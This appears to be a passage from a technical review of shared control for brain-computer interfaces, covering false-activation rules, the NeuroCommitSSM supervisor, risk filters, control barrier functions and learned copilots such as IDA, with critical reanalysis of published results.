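Each rule has a drawback. Dwell delayed the start by half a second. Cooldown discarded three high scores, which was right if they were an echo of the first command but wrong if the user wanted to move again. A command to stop should always be exempt from cooldown. Hysteresis makes a false activation last longer, because the score has to fall below the lower stopping threshold to end it.

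Dwell can let through more false commands than a simple calculation suggests, because overlapping windows aren't independent and rest can produce long stretches of false evidence. If the windows were independent and 5% of rest windows scored above the threshold, three in a row would occur about twice an hour. In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) ran a patient's daytime decoder on 86 hours of recordings from nights when she wasn't using the device. It produced 245 unintended clicks per hour. A second detector, which responded only to activity lasting more than 7.6 seconds, still fired 13 times per hour.

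Designers can also relax dwell by requiring most, rather than all, of the recent classifications to agree. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a man with an implant typed by attempting to close his hand. The decoder classified his brain activity ten times per second, and each click started a one-second cooldown. When all of the last seven classifications had to be "grasp", the system detected 94.9% of his attempts and produced 1.7 false clicks per hour. When only four of the seven had to be, it detected 97.8% and produced 6.0 false clicks per hour, and clicks appeared a quarter of a second sooner. He preferred the four-of-seven setting. The differences in sensitivity and false clicks could be due to chance, and both false-click rates were measured while he was spelling, so they don't show how often the decoder would click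 during an hour of rest.

### Signals that rest rarely imitates

Another approach keeps the device inactive until the user produces a signal that is unlikely to occur by accident. Leinders and colleagues needed a signal that their patient could produce with her eyes closed, because tape kept them shut at night. She attempted to move her hand during one four-second cycle of her ventilator, rested during the next, and repeated this for about a minute and a half. The system called a caregiver if it detected enough correctly timed changes in her brain activity.

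Over 337 logged nights, false calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. When the researchers reduced the requirement from 11 repetitions to 10, the system made two false calls the following night, and they went back to 11 because she preferred missed calls to false ones. The man with the speller preferred false clicks to missed ones. Both preferences make sense because a false call at night wakes two people, while a false click can be fixed with one deletion.

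Ninety seconds is far too long for steering an arm. A faster signal is possible if the user still controls some muscles. In the armband study, the system ignored everything until the user snapped their fingers, and a second snap made it ignore input again. It ignored more than 99.9% of unintended activity, but missed 19% of snaps when people were controlling a small robot and 25% when they were dismissing an alarm. These figures leave out two of the 20 participants, one with seven false activations and one with 141 missed snaps. Participants generally preferred missed snaps to false activations, but became frustrated when they had to repeat a snap several times. Missing the second snap is riskier than missing the first, because the device keeps accepting commands while the user goes back to typing.

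Many people with paralysis can't snap their fingers but can clench their teeth. In *CVT-Based Asynchronous BCI for Brain-Controlled Robot Navigation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) had eight healthy people wake a robot by clenching their teeth, with a threshold set for each person so that talking and swallowing wouldn't trigger it. Rest detection is still needed after the wake signal, because a user may wake the device and then pause to think.

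### NeuroCommitSSM

NeuroCommitSSM, which Sultan and colleagues published in July 2026, combines timing rules with checks on the robot's surroundings. A neural network receives EEG, muscle signals and eye-tracking data. For each time window, it estimates the probability that the user is acting instead of resting and gives a readiness score from 0 to 1 for starting a movement. If the probability of action is too low, the system sets readiness to zero. If the score then passes the dwell and hysteresis checks, the system registers a "commit".

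A commit alone doesn't move the arm. A supervisor switches between three states. In "hold" the arm waits, in "assist" the system tries to make the movement possible, and in "commit" the arm carries it out. Entering "commit" requires a clear and stable camera view of the target, a reachable arm position, and a collision-free path within the joint limits, all of which must last for a set time. If any of these conditions fails during the movement, the supervisor aborts the movement.

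Sultan and colleagues tested the network on 32 people doing five everyday tasks. Each test used a person whose data they had left out of training, and they repeated the tests with one or two of the three sensor types missing. The table compares the network with two others under the same commit rules. Coverage is the share of trials with at least one commit. The hourly figures are based on one window every 0.25 seconds, or 14,400 per hour.

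| Network and sensors | Accuracy, action or rest | False commits per 1,000 rest windows | Per hour of rest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCommitSSM, all sensors | 95% | 0.75 | 11 | 30% |
| Transformer, all sensors | 89% | 6.5 | 93 | 85% |
| NeuroCommitSSM, EEG only | 79% | 0.29 | 4 | 18% |
| Convolutional network, EEG only | 56% | 100 | 1,440 | 85% |

The headline figure of 0.75 therefore means a false commit about every five and a half minutes. A user who kept the system on for 9.5 hours a day and rested 90% of the time would get around 90 false commits a day. This estimate assumes that long rests resemble the short ones in the experiment, where the commit rules reset with every trial. The rate also varied a lot between people.

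Eleven per hour is still low for this field. *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* reports 0.5 to 2.8 false detections per minute for earlier self-paced systems, or 30 to 168 per hour. But those systems detected 67–85% of real attempts, and NeuroCommitSSM produced a commit in only 30% of trials. Sultan and colleagues attribute the low coverage to deliberately cautious rules that reject brief spikes.

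Low coverage makes the false commits more serious, because they make up a larger share of all commits. Someone who tries to use the arm ten times an hour would get about three genuine commits and 11 false ones, so nearly four out of five commits would be false before the supervisor checks them.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage over the other networks comes from a better network and how much from stricter settings. The transformer responds to nearly three times as many trials, and raising its thresholds would reduce both its coverage and its false commits. A fair comparison would use thresholds that give both networks the same coverage.

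The study's ablation results suggest that the settings matter a great deal. In the ablation study, the complete NeuroCommitSSM averages 7.5 false commits per 1,000 rest windows across the three scenarios with one sensor missing, compared with 0.5 for the same scenarios in the main results. Looser thresholds in the ablation study would explain the gap. At 7.5, NeuroCommitSSM is no better than the transformer, which averages 7.2.

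The network is much worse at identifying which task the user wants to do than at detecting whether they want to do one at all. It identified the right task out of five 66% of the time with all sensors and 35% with EEG alone. Sultan and colleagues argue that this doesn't make starting less safe, since the supervisor doesn't use the task prediction to decide when to start. That is true, but an arm that starts at the right moment can still do the wrong task.

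### The robot test and its missing user

To test the supervisor, Sultan and colleagues replayed recorded signals from 42 trials to a real robot arm, once with each of four versions. A false start is a movement that began while the person in the recording was resting. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| What the arm needs to start | False starts | Aborted | Success | Reported time | Time per successful run |
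|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit only | 11.9% | 0% | 40.5% | 16.8 s | 41 s |
| Feasible scene only | 100% | 54.8% | 42.9% | 19.4 s | 45 s |
| Both, without "assist" | 7.1% | 19.0% | 73.8% | 33.8 s | 46 s |
| Full supervisor | 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 46.3 s | 47 s |

Among successful runs, the full supervisor took only about six seconds longer than the simplest version. The reported times make it look almost three times slower because the averages count failed runs as zero seconds, which makes a version that failed more often look faster.

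The rise in success, from 17 trials to 41, is too large to be chance. The drop in false starts, from five trials to one, is much weaker evidence. Even in the most favourable case, a difference that large would turn up about one time in eight if the two versions were equally good.

The success rate seems too high given the 30% coverage. The full supervisor can't start without a commit, so at least 41 of the 42 trials must have produced one, whereas a random sample would have produced about 13. Sultan and colleagues say they didn't retune the thresholds for this test. Perhaps the 42 trials had unusually clear signals, or the replay gave each one more time to produce a commit. If the trials were selected because they contained a commit, 97.6% is the success rate after a commit, and the success rate for a fresh attempt would be about 29%.

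The scenes also favoured the supervisor. When the arm started on a commit alone, every start came when the cameras had no valid, stable view of the target, so the feasibility checks could block every one. If a glass and a kettle were in plain view and within reach, the checks would let most false commits through. The version that started whenever the scene allowed it made a false start in every trial, which shows that feasibility is a poor sign of intention. Its success rate was still 43%, so a run could count as a success even if the arm had moved before the person wanted it to.

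Nobody was controlling the arm during the replay, and Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that replay can't replace live tests. A recorded signal stays the same whatever the arm does. A live user can try again, perhaps harder, after a failed attempt. A user who sees the arm move by itself may also tense up, which would change the muscle signals that the network uses to detect whether the user is ready.

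## Risk filters: blocking commands by their consequences

A risk filter blocks or replaces a command based on its predicted consequences, however confident the decoder is. It is needed because checks on the user's signal would pass a confident, deliberate-looking "right" command even if it sent the arm into a boiling kettle. GUARDIAN's logical checks and NeuroCommitSSM's feasibility checks are simple risk filters.

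Of the 66 studies in the review by Padfield and colleagues, 18 explicitly discuss shared control, which they use mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation.

Some filters reject commands that are implausible in the setting, and others reject commands that are dangerous. A turn into a wall is both, whereas turning around in an empty corridor is unusual but harmless. Reaching for a hot kettle is dangerous even when the user wants tea.

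### Rejecting commands that don't fit the surroundings

Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007), in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, built a plausibility filter for a simulated wheelchair. Twice a second, an EEG decoder assigned probabilities to "forward", "left" and "right". Meanwhile, a laser scanner looked for openings wider than the wheelchair plus a safety margin, and the software used these to give each command a second probability. At a junction with a wall on the right, "forward" and "left" got 50% each and "right" got zero. The wheelchair then executed the command with the highest product:

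score = probability from EEG × probability from surroundings

Suppose the decoder gives "right" a probability of 90%, "left" 7% and "forward" 3%. A confidence gate would let "right" through. The filter instead multiplies these probabilities by its own, which gives scores of 0 for "right", 0.035 for "left" and 0.015 for "forward", so the wheelchair turns left. Averaging the probabilities would still select "right", with 45%. Vanacker and colleagues chose multiplication because their decoder was sometimes very confident in the wrong command.

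Two able-bodied beginners drove the wheelchair over five days, saying their intended direction aloud so that the researchers could check each command against it. The filter improved the share of correct commands by 7.25% for one participant and 7.70% for the other, and their average speeds rose by 18% and 23%.

The filter helped most when decoding was poor. On day 2, the first participant reached the goal within four minutes in 80% of sessions with the filter and 40% without it. On day 5, when the participant's decoding was best, the success rate was 60% with the filter and 100% without it. These percentages are consistent with five sessions with the filter and five without it each day, so the reversal may be due to only two failed sessions.

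A clearer problem appeared when the second participant tried to turn around in a corridor. The filter was based on the assumption that users always want to move forward smoothly, so it rejected many correct commands. The participants had also learned this manoeuvre while driving without the filter, which the researchers switched on and off without telling them. Vanacker and colleagues suggest adapting the filter to each user's driving habits and typical decoding errors, and reducing its influence when decoding is good.

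The wheelchair also had a separate obstacle-avoidance program that took over near walls. Participants used it in ways the designers hadn't intended. Sometimes they let it guide the wheelchair along a wall, which took little effort, and sometimes they drove towards a wall so that the program would slow them down and give them more time to choose a direction.

### A copilot that learns what to block

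In *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3*, Phang and Hirata (2023) trained a neural network to recognise dangerous commands. They tested it in a game where the player moves left, right, up or down on a 16 × 16 grid to reach targets. Crossing the boundary counts as a failure and ends the round.

Two classifiers decode each command from the same EEG. One uses signal strength in five frequency bands, and the other uses correlations between pairs of electrodes. An autonomous agent also proposes a move. It learned the game with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which one network chooses actions and two others estimate their long-term reward. Training uses the lower of the two estimates because a single estimate tends to be too high. The agent's only inputs are the positions of the player and the current target.

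Another network, the blocker, receives the same positions and a proposed move. It learned to predict the penalty for failing by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and what happened. The copilot combines everything in four steps:

1. If the two EEG classifiers agree, it selects their command.
2. If they disagree but the agent's move matches one of them, it selects that command.
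3. If all three differ, it averages the classifiers' probabilities and selects the most probable command.
4. If the blocker predicts that the selected command will cause a failure, the copilot executes the agent's move instead.

Some versions of the game also contained hidden targets, which the user could see but the agent could not. They represent anything the agent's sensors or training missed. Visible targets were worth one point each, and hidden targets were worth ten.

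### What the blocker achieved in the game

Phang and Hirata compared six control schemes using EEG recordings from 12 healthy people. Each scheme ran for 1,000 steps in each version of the game. The table gives averages, with two figures for visible targets because there were two versions.

| Control scheme | Failures | Visible targets | Hidden targets | "Human workload" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 107 and 100 (corrected) | 1.1 (corrected) | 0% |
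| EEG alone | 4.9 | not stated | 7.3 | 100% |
| EEG with blocker | 0 | 53 and 44 | not stated | no significant change |
| Copilot without blocker | similar to EEG alone | similar to EEG alone | similar to EEG alone | 48% |
| Copilot, blocker on step 3 only | 0 | similar to EEG alone | similar to EEG alone | similar to copilot without blocker |
| Copilot with full blocker | 0 | 62 and 51 | 6.1 | 11% |

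The figures are corrected for an apparently misplaced decimal point in the preprint. The preprint reports 1,068 and 1,002 visible targets for the agent, which is impossible in 1,000 steps because random positions on this grid are about 11 steps apart on average. It also reports 11 hidden targets for the agent but describes this as poor compared with 7.3.

Adding the blocker to EEG control was enough to eliminate the failures. The rest of the copilot added seven to nine visible targets. Blocking only the commands from step 3 also eliminated failures, which suggests that commands backed by both classifiers, or by one classifier and the agent, rarely led over the boundary.

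But this danger was easy to learn. Only 64 of the 1,024 combinations of square and move cross the boundary, and one line of code could forbid them all. The full copilot blocked about 4.4 commands per 1,000 steps, or around 53 across the 12 participants in one version of the game. Even if all 53 were dangerous and the copilot missed none, its true miss rate could still be up to about 5%. A kitchen contains many more kinds of danger, so a learned blocker would need far more testing there.

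The fall in "human workload" from 100% to 11% is misleading because the measure does not capture effort. The figures match the share of reached targets that were hidden from the agent, although the preprint's formula puts visible targets in the numerator. Human commands still accounted for 99.56% of actions with the full copilot, so a live user would have to imagine movements almost the whole time.

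It is also doubtful that the copilot beat the agent alone. By the corrected figures, the copilot's targets were worth about 112–123 game points and the agent's about 111–118. Phang and Hirata report that the copilot scored 407 and the agent 93 on a measure that rewards human involvement and low "workload". The agent's 93 can't be right, because the agent reached at least 100 visible targets without penalties and the adjustments can't lower its score.

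The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Shared autonomy between human electroencephalography and TD3 deep reinforcement learning*, repeats the claim that the copilot significantly outperformed both EEG alone and the agent alone. It gives no figures to check against those in the preprint, and it omits the preprint's statement that the copilot reached more hidden targets than the agent.

### Safe commands can still be wrong

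A risk filter catches a misclassification only when the resulting movement is dangerous. If the player is in the middle of the grid and the decoder outputs "right" when the user wants "left", the filter does not block the command. It also does not stop a wheelchair from turning the wrong way in an empty room.

A second set of recordings, from nine people, shows how little this can help with a poor decoder. The decoder's accuracy averaged 31.55%, where guessing would give 25%. The full copilot still had no failures, but it reached only 20 visible targets.

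Phang and Hirata then tested a variant that gives the agent more control. The agent plays alone until human input arrives, for example because a hidden target has appeared, and then the full copilot takes over. The number of visible targets rose to 43, and there were still no failures. Human commands accounted for about 634 of the 1,000 steps. At the original accuracy, about 430 of those commands would be wrong. The blocker stopped about 11, although the agent may have corrected some of the wrong commands in step 2.

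The variant had a perfect safety record, but it reached only 1.2 hidden targets on average, hardly more than the 1.1 that the agent reached by accident when playing alone. Adding human input also reduced the number of visible targets reached by more than half, from about 100 for the agent alone.

The handover would also be harder with a real device. In the simulation, the presence of a hidden target could mark when the user needed control. A real device would have to detect this from the EEG, and a false activation would take control away from the agent at the wrong time.

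*Brain-controlled operator model-driven deep reinforcement learning for adaptive brain-machine collaborative control* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that adaptive control helped most when EEG accuracy was low. Xu and colleagues trained the copilot of a target-searching robot with commands from a simulated human operator.

### An improvement created by the formula

Phang and Hirata also claim that the copilot makes EEG decoding more accurate. They introduce a disparity index, d, which is 0 when the agent and the user always choose the same action and 1 when they never do. They calculated what the accuracy would be for each value of d from 0 to 1, but didn't measure d in the game. The calculated average improvement was 11.4% at d = 0 and 5.2% at d = 1.

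Their formula is roughly:

accuracy = (share decided in steps 1 and 2 × chance that either classifier is right + share decided in step 3 × chance that the averaged output is right) × chance that the blocker does not intervene

The formula counts a command as correct whenever either classifier is right, even if step 2 selects the wrong output. Suppose the user wants to go left to a hidden target. One classifier outputs "left", the other outputs "right", and the agent would go right. Step 2 selects "right", so the player moves away from the target, but the formula still counts the command as correct.

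The result at d = 1 can't be a real improvement. If the agent never agrees with either classifier, step 2 never applies. In step 1, both classifiers give the same command the highest probability, so averaging their probabilities would select that command too. Step 3 already uses the average. So before the blocker intervenes, the copilot outputs the same commands as the averaged classifiers alone.

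The formula improved accuracy most for people with the worst decoders. At d = 0.5, accuracy rose by 14.5% for a participant who started at 29% and by 3.3% for one who started at 94%. Phang and Hirata see this as evidence that the agent helps where decoding is poor, but a decoder with 94% accuracy has little room to improve under any formula.

Using the agent to settle disagreements between classifiers is still reasonable, because the agent's move is good evidence about which classifier is right when the user and the agent are heading for the same target. But if the user wants something that the agent can't see, the same rule favours the wrong classifier.

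### Control barrier functions

When designers can describe a danger mathematically, they don't have to train a blocker to recognise it. They can use a control barrier function, which calculates a number, h, from the state of the device. The safe states are those where h is zero or more. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α (alpha) is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, meaning the device has plenty of safety margin, but doesn't let it fall below zero. A device that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, as long as the model is accurate and the device can always carry out a command that meets the condition.

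Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the user's original command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives this standard form, and *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes its use as a filter on any reference command. The guarantee holds wherever the command comes from, even if the decoder outputs commands at random.

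A wheelchair driving straight at a wall makes a simple example. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. The wheelchair needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the wheelchair accelerates at u, then d shrinks at a rate of v and the stopping distance grows at a rate of v × u/b. Putting these into the safety condition gives

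u ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the wheelchair is moving at 1 metre per second. It can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The decoder outputs "forward", which corresponds to an acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest allowed acceleration | What the wheelchair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0.5 | accelerates at 0.3, as commanded |
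| 2 m | 1 m | 0 | keeps its speed |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.25 | brakes at half strength |
| 1 m | 0 m | −0.5 | brakes at full strength |

Each row assumes the same speed to show how the limit changes with distance. If the wheelchair were approaching the wall continuously, the filter would have slowed it before the last row. The device's sensors supply the distance and speed, so the filter doesn't have to wait for the decoder or for the user to notice the wall.

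Raising α delays the intervention. With α at 2, the filter would pass the command to accelerate unchanged at 2 metres, and the wheelchair would have to brake harder later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter with a similar adjustable setting. The paper contrasts it with filters that usually intervene only at the edge of the safe set, which leave the user in control for longer but can act abruptly.

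### When no small correction works

If someone steps out half a metre in front of the wheelchair, it would need to brake at 1 metre per second squared, twice what it can do, so no available command meets the safety condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to check in advance where this can happen, for systems whose motion follows linear equations.

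*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) avoids these dead ends by calculating a set of states from which the device can always stay safe, even with disturbances up to a chosen size. At each step, the controller makes the smallest change to the user's command that keeps the next state in that set. It can also choose among several safe regions around an obstacle, so it doesn't force the user to pass on one side. In a study with 66 people in a simulated environment, the controller improved performance, trust and perceived control and reduced workload. A noisy decoder would make the task harder, because if it mistakes "right" for "left", the closest safe command may take the device around the wrong side of the obstacle.

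A filter that makes the smallest safe change to a command can also leave a device stuck. If a wheelchair is heading straight for a pillar and the user keeps commanding "forward", the filter may remove the forward motion and leave the wheelchair stopped in front of the pillar. The user can steer around it, but only if the decoder recognises the turn. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted stopping points, as well as endless loops and unbounded paths.

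### Taking over a brain-controlled vehicle

*Sliding-Mode Nonlinear Predictive Control of Brain-Controlled Mobile Robots* applies the idea of minimal change to brain control. Its controller predicts the robot's movement and departs from the user's intention only as much as safety requires.

A simpler method is to hand control to an obstacle-avoidance controller when the robot enters an unsafe state. *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* (Razzaq, Brahimi and colleagues, 2024) uses this method with a robot that the user steers by looking at flickering patterns. The system completed 94.3% of tasks, compared with 79.3% for direct brain control. A comparison controller without the new self-learning part completed 92.9%, so self-learning added little. The switch depends only on the robot's state, so it overrides a user who is already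 steering away from the obstacle.

In *Brain-Controlled Wheeled Mobile Robots*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) have the user control a path-following robot through brain responses to flickering lights until an event triggers a takeover by a predictive controller. With a fixed trigger, such as being 20 centimetres off the path, the controller would take over when the robot is 21 centimetres away and already returning, but not when it is 19 centimetres away and moving away fast. They therefore use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch.

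Compared with a fixed threshold, the learned trigger kept the robot about as close to the path, reduced its heading error by 32% and lowered the "intrusion rate" by 58%. This is good evidence that a better-timed takeover can leave the user with more control. But following a path is an easier case than choosing between a glass and a kettle, because the controller already has the correct route.

In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025), a participant in California used a brain-computer interface to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E remotely in Michigan. The participant controlled speed and steering with a cursor, in a closed urban test facility and through a predefined obstacle course. The final system added a "click" command for a full stop, which the participant used in a simulated town with traffic. A stop command like this still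 has to pass through the decoder, so it can fail where a risk filter would work.

### Halting or substituting

When a filter rejects a command, it may also have to send a brake command, because the device may still be carrying out an earlier one. In Vanacker and colleagues' wheelchair, one "forward" command could keep the chair moving for up to ten seconds, so a filter that only blocked the next "forward" could let it travel several more metres.

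Phang and Hirata's copilot substitutes the agent's move, which helps if the agent and the user want the same thing. As with a confidence gate, the accuracy required depends on the harm of a wrong step relative to the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, substituting is better than halting only when the agent is right more than 80% of the time.

A control barrier function stays closer to the user's command, but this is less useful when the decoder has misclassified that command. Suppose the user wants the glass on the left and the decoder repeatedly outputs "right", towards the kettle. The filter lets the arm approach the kettle and stops it at the edge of the safe area. A copilot that had identified the glass as the goal could turn the arm around.

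Changing a command can also cause new errors. In *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024), participants often thought the robot had misread their commands when it was blending them with its own. They then steered in the opposite direction, which slowed the robot further. Some collisions still happened just after the start, when the robot relied mostly on the user's commands. A separate risk filter could help then because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the goal.

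### Wrong models, unseen hazards and false blocks

Every risk filter depends on a model of the world, and the three designs fail in different ways when that model is wrong. Vanacker and colleagues' filter relied on overly strong assumptions about how people drive, so it blocked harmless turns. A learned blocker may make the wrong decision in situations that were rare in its training. This is a particular concern with a noisy decoder, which can take a device into places a competent agent would never go.

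A control barrier function can fail because of a small error in its physical model. Suppose a wet floor reduces the wheelchair's braking from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second squared, but the filter still assumes 0.5. If the wheelchair starts its emergency stop 1 metre from the wall at 1 metre per second, it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second. Designers can plan for weaker braking, as Chaubey and colleagues do with bounded disturbances, but the wheelchair then has to slow down earlier even when the floor is dry.

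None of these filters can respond to a hazard missing from both the sensor data and the model. The user may still notice it, and *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2025) studies how EEG feedback from the user could help a robot detect and avoid obstacles in real time. Phang and Hirata's game had hidden targets, but missing one affected only the score. The game had no hidden dangers, so the zero failure rate isn't evidence of how the blocker handles hazards it can't detect.

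Even a fairly accurate filter can make more false blocks than correct ones. Suppose five of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and the filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It will make about five correct blocks and 20 false ones. Some of the false blocks will stop commands that were decoded correctly, and the user may have to repeat those through a slow decoder. If the filter treats every approach to a hot kettle as dangerous, repeating the command won't help. A more useful rule would let the gripper reach the handle slowly while keeping it away from the hot sides, but the cameras would then have to locate the handle reliably.

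A faulty sensor can make the filter dangerous. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system repeatedly intervened because of faulty sensor data, with catastrophic consequences. Their filter limits the automation instead of the human. It compares the flight with a model of how the pilot would fly unassisted and can always reduce the automation's input to zero. In F-16 simulations, this stopped faulty assistance from gradually shifting the limits meant to contain it.

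A wheelchair with a suspected sensor fault would usually do better to brake gently and call for help than to switch off the automation. Switching it off is a reasonable fallback for a trained pilot with working controls, but it would leave a wheelchair user with a 60% accurate decoder relying on unreliable commands.

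## Learned copilots that correct commands

A learned copilot can change any command, whereas a risk filter intervenes only when a command is about to cause harm, so most misclassifications pass through it. The copilot receives the decoded command and the state of the device, and outputs the action that tended to work best in similar situations during training. Designers choose the reward and the training data, and the copilot learns by practice to correct commands, usually in a simulator.

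### Learning what a command is worth

An early example is *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a neural network to estimate the value of each available action, meaning the total reward likely to follow it. The user's command is one of the network's inputs. According to *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the copilot considers only actions whose value is near enough to the highest, and takes the one closest to the user's command.

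Suppose earlier commands have pointed to the glass on the arm's left, not the kettle on its right. The network gives "left" a value of 10, "slightly left" 9, "straight" 7 and "right" 2. The decoder then outputs "right" by mistake. If the copilot accepts any action worth at least 80% of the best one, it moves the arm slightly left; if it accepts anything worth at least 60%, it moves the arm straight ahead. The designer has to tune this tolerance, which works much like the weight in a linear blend.

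The camera image can't show which object the user wants, so only the commands can lead the network to favour the glass. Training includes many episodes in which the decoder output "right" but the reward was on the left. With enough training, the network's actions should account for both the decoder's confusion matrix and how often the user wants each object. A network with memory can also combine evidence from several commands, as Bayesian inference does, although its belief about what the user wants can't be read off directly.

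### Corrections too small to change direction

A more cautious design executes the user's command and adds a small correction, called a residual:

action = command + α × correction

The correction ranges from −1 to 1 in each direction, and α sets its maximum size. If the command moves the arm 20 millimetres to the right and α is 5 millimetres, the arm moves between 15 and 25 millimetres to the right. The copilot can't reverse that movement, which limits the harm if it infers the wrong goal but also prevents it from correcting a decoder that output "right" instead of "left".

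Residuals are useful when the user's direction is right but the movement isn't precise enough. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them on three assembly tasks with clearances below one millimetre. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Both groups steered a robot arm with a hand-operated controller rather than brain signals.

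The copilot raised success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and participants reported a lower workload. In the peg task, it steadied the gripper above the peg but let the user decide when to grasp. With a brain decoder, that would prevent the copilot from closing the gripper on its own, but a false "grasp" command could still close it.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models correct commands by making them more like an expert's actions. McMahan and colleagues trained one on 10 million examples of what an expert program did in each situation, after removing all information about the expert's goal. Training adds random noise to the expert's actions, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so that the model can remove it.

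When a user is in control, the copilot adds noise to the user's command and then removes noise step by step. The result is close to the original command but more typical of an expert. The diffusion ratio sets how much noise the copilot adds. A ratio of 0 leaves the command unchanged, while a ratio of 1 adds so much noise that the copilot outputs a typical expert action, whatever the user wanted. McMahan and colleagues used 0.2, which had worked best in an earlier study.

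A learned copilot of this kind corrects commands that no expert would give in the current situation. But if the user wants the glass and the decoder wrongly outputs "right", the copilot may not correct the error, because an expert who wanted the kettle would move right. It may instead turn the shaky command into a smooth reach for the kettle. Li and colleagues saw the same failure when they substituted brain recordings for a different target, and their learned policy competently picked up the wrong cube.

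Constant correction can also ruin good commands. In one of McMahan and colleagues' simulations, a two-jointed arm had to reach targets that could appear anywhere. An expert program hit 18.8 targets per minute on its own but none with the diffusion copilot. The researchers suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the exact target from the commands.

### Intervening only when every goal agrees

Their solution, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), uses the diffusion copilot's action only when it is better than the user's for every possible goal. For each goal g, a network trained alongside the expert estimates the value Q of both actions. The copilot then calculates a score:

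A = (1 / number of goals) × Σ_g sign[Q(copilot's action, g) − Q(user's action, g)]

The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The copilot intervenes only if A equals 1.

The table applies this rule to the glass and the kettle, using invented values. In each pair, the first value is for the decoded command and the second is for the copilot's alternative.

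| Decoded command | Alternative | If the user wants the glass | If the user wants the kettle | A | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "right" | "left" | 4, 8 | 8, 4 | 0 | moves right |
| "grasp" in empty air | "forward" | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 1 | moves forward |

IDA corrects the useless grasp because it helps with neither goal. It doesn't correct "right", even if the user wants the glass and every earlier command was "left", because the rule ignores how probable each goal is. A copilot that weighted each goal by its probability, with 90% on the glass, would value "left" at 7.6 and "right" at 4.4, so it would correct the command. It would also overrule the user in the one case in ten where they wanted the kettle.

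A single unlikely goal can therefore prevent a useful correction. If a sponge lies between the gripper's fingers, "grasp" is the best action for a user who wants the sponge, so the score falls to 0.33 and the gripper closes, even if the user is unlikely to want it. McMahan and colleagues suggest that a future version could drop improbable goals, but the copilot would then depend again on an estimate of the user's goal, which a run of misread commands can distort.

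Under this rule, every intervention replaces the user's command with a better one for their real goal, provided that goal is on the list and the value estimates are accurate. However, the estimates assume that an expert will finish the task. Passing close to a boiling kettle may be fine for an expert but too risky for someone whose decoder is right 70% of the time.

McMahan and colleagues also prove that IDA does at least as well as a near-perfect user, and at least as well as the copilot if the user's actions are close to the worst possible. Most people with a noisy decoder fall between these extremes, where the guarantee is very weak. The proof allows for a loss of up to

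β × D × R × [d / (1 − d)]²

where β measures how much the copilot intervenes, D how much its actions differ from the user's, R is the range of rewards per step, and d is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With a typical d of 0.99, the last term is 9,801. Total rewards can't differ by more than 100 × R, so the guarantee is informative only if β × D is below about 1%.

### How well IDA worked

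Eight people tested IDA in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a rocket between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places. Each person used a game controller to play 90 rounds with each control method, without being told which method was active.

| Control method | Landed at the flags | Crashed | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
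| Constant diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

IDA had the highest success rate, and participants rated it easier and more controllable than the constant copilot. But it crashed more than twice as often. Someone choosing a copilot for a wheelchair might accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer crashes.

The game also suits IDA's rule because most failures without help were crashes, and a rocket about to flip over is at risk of crashing wherever the flags are. IDA intervened mainly at the start, when the game gives the rocket a random push, and at touchdown.

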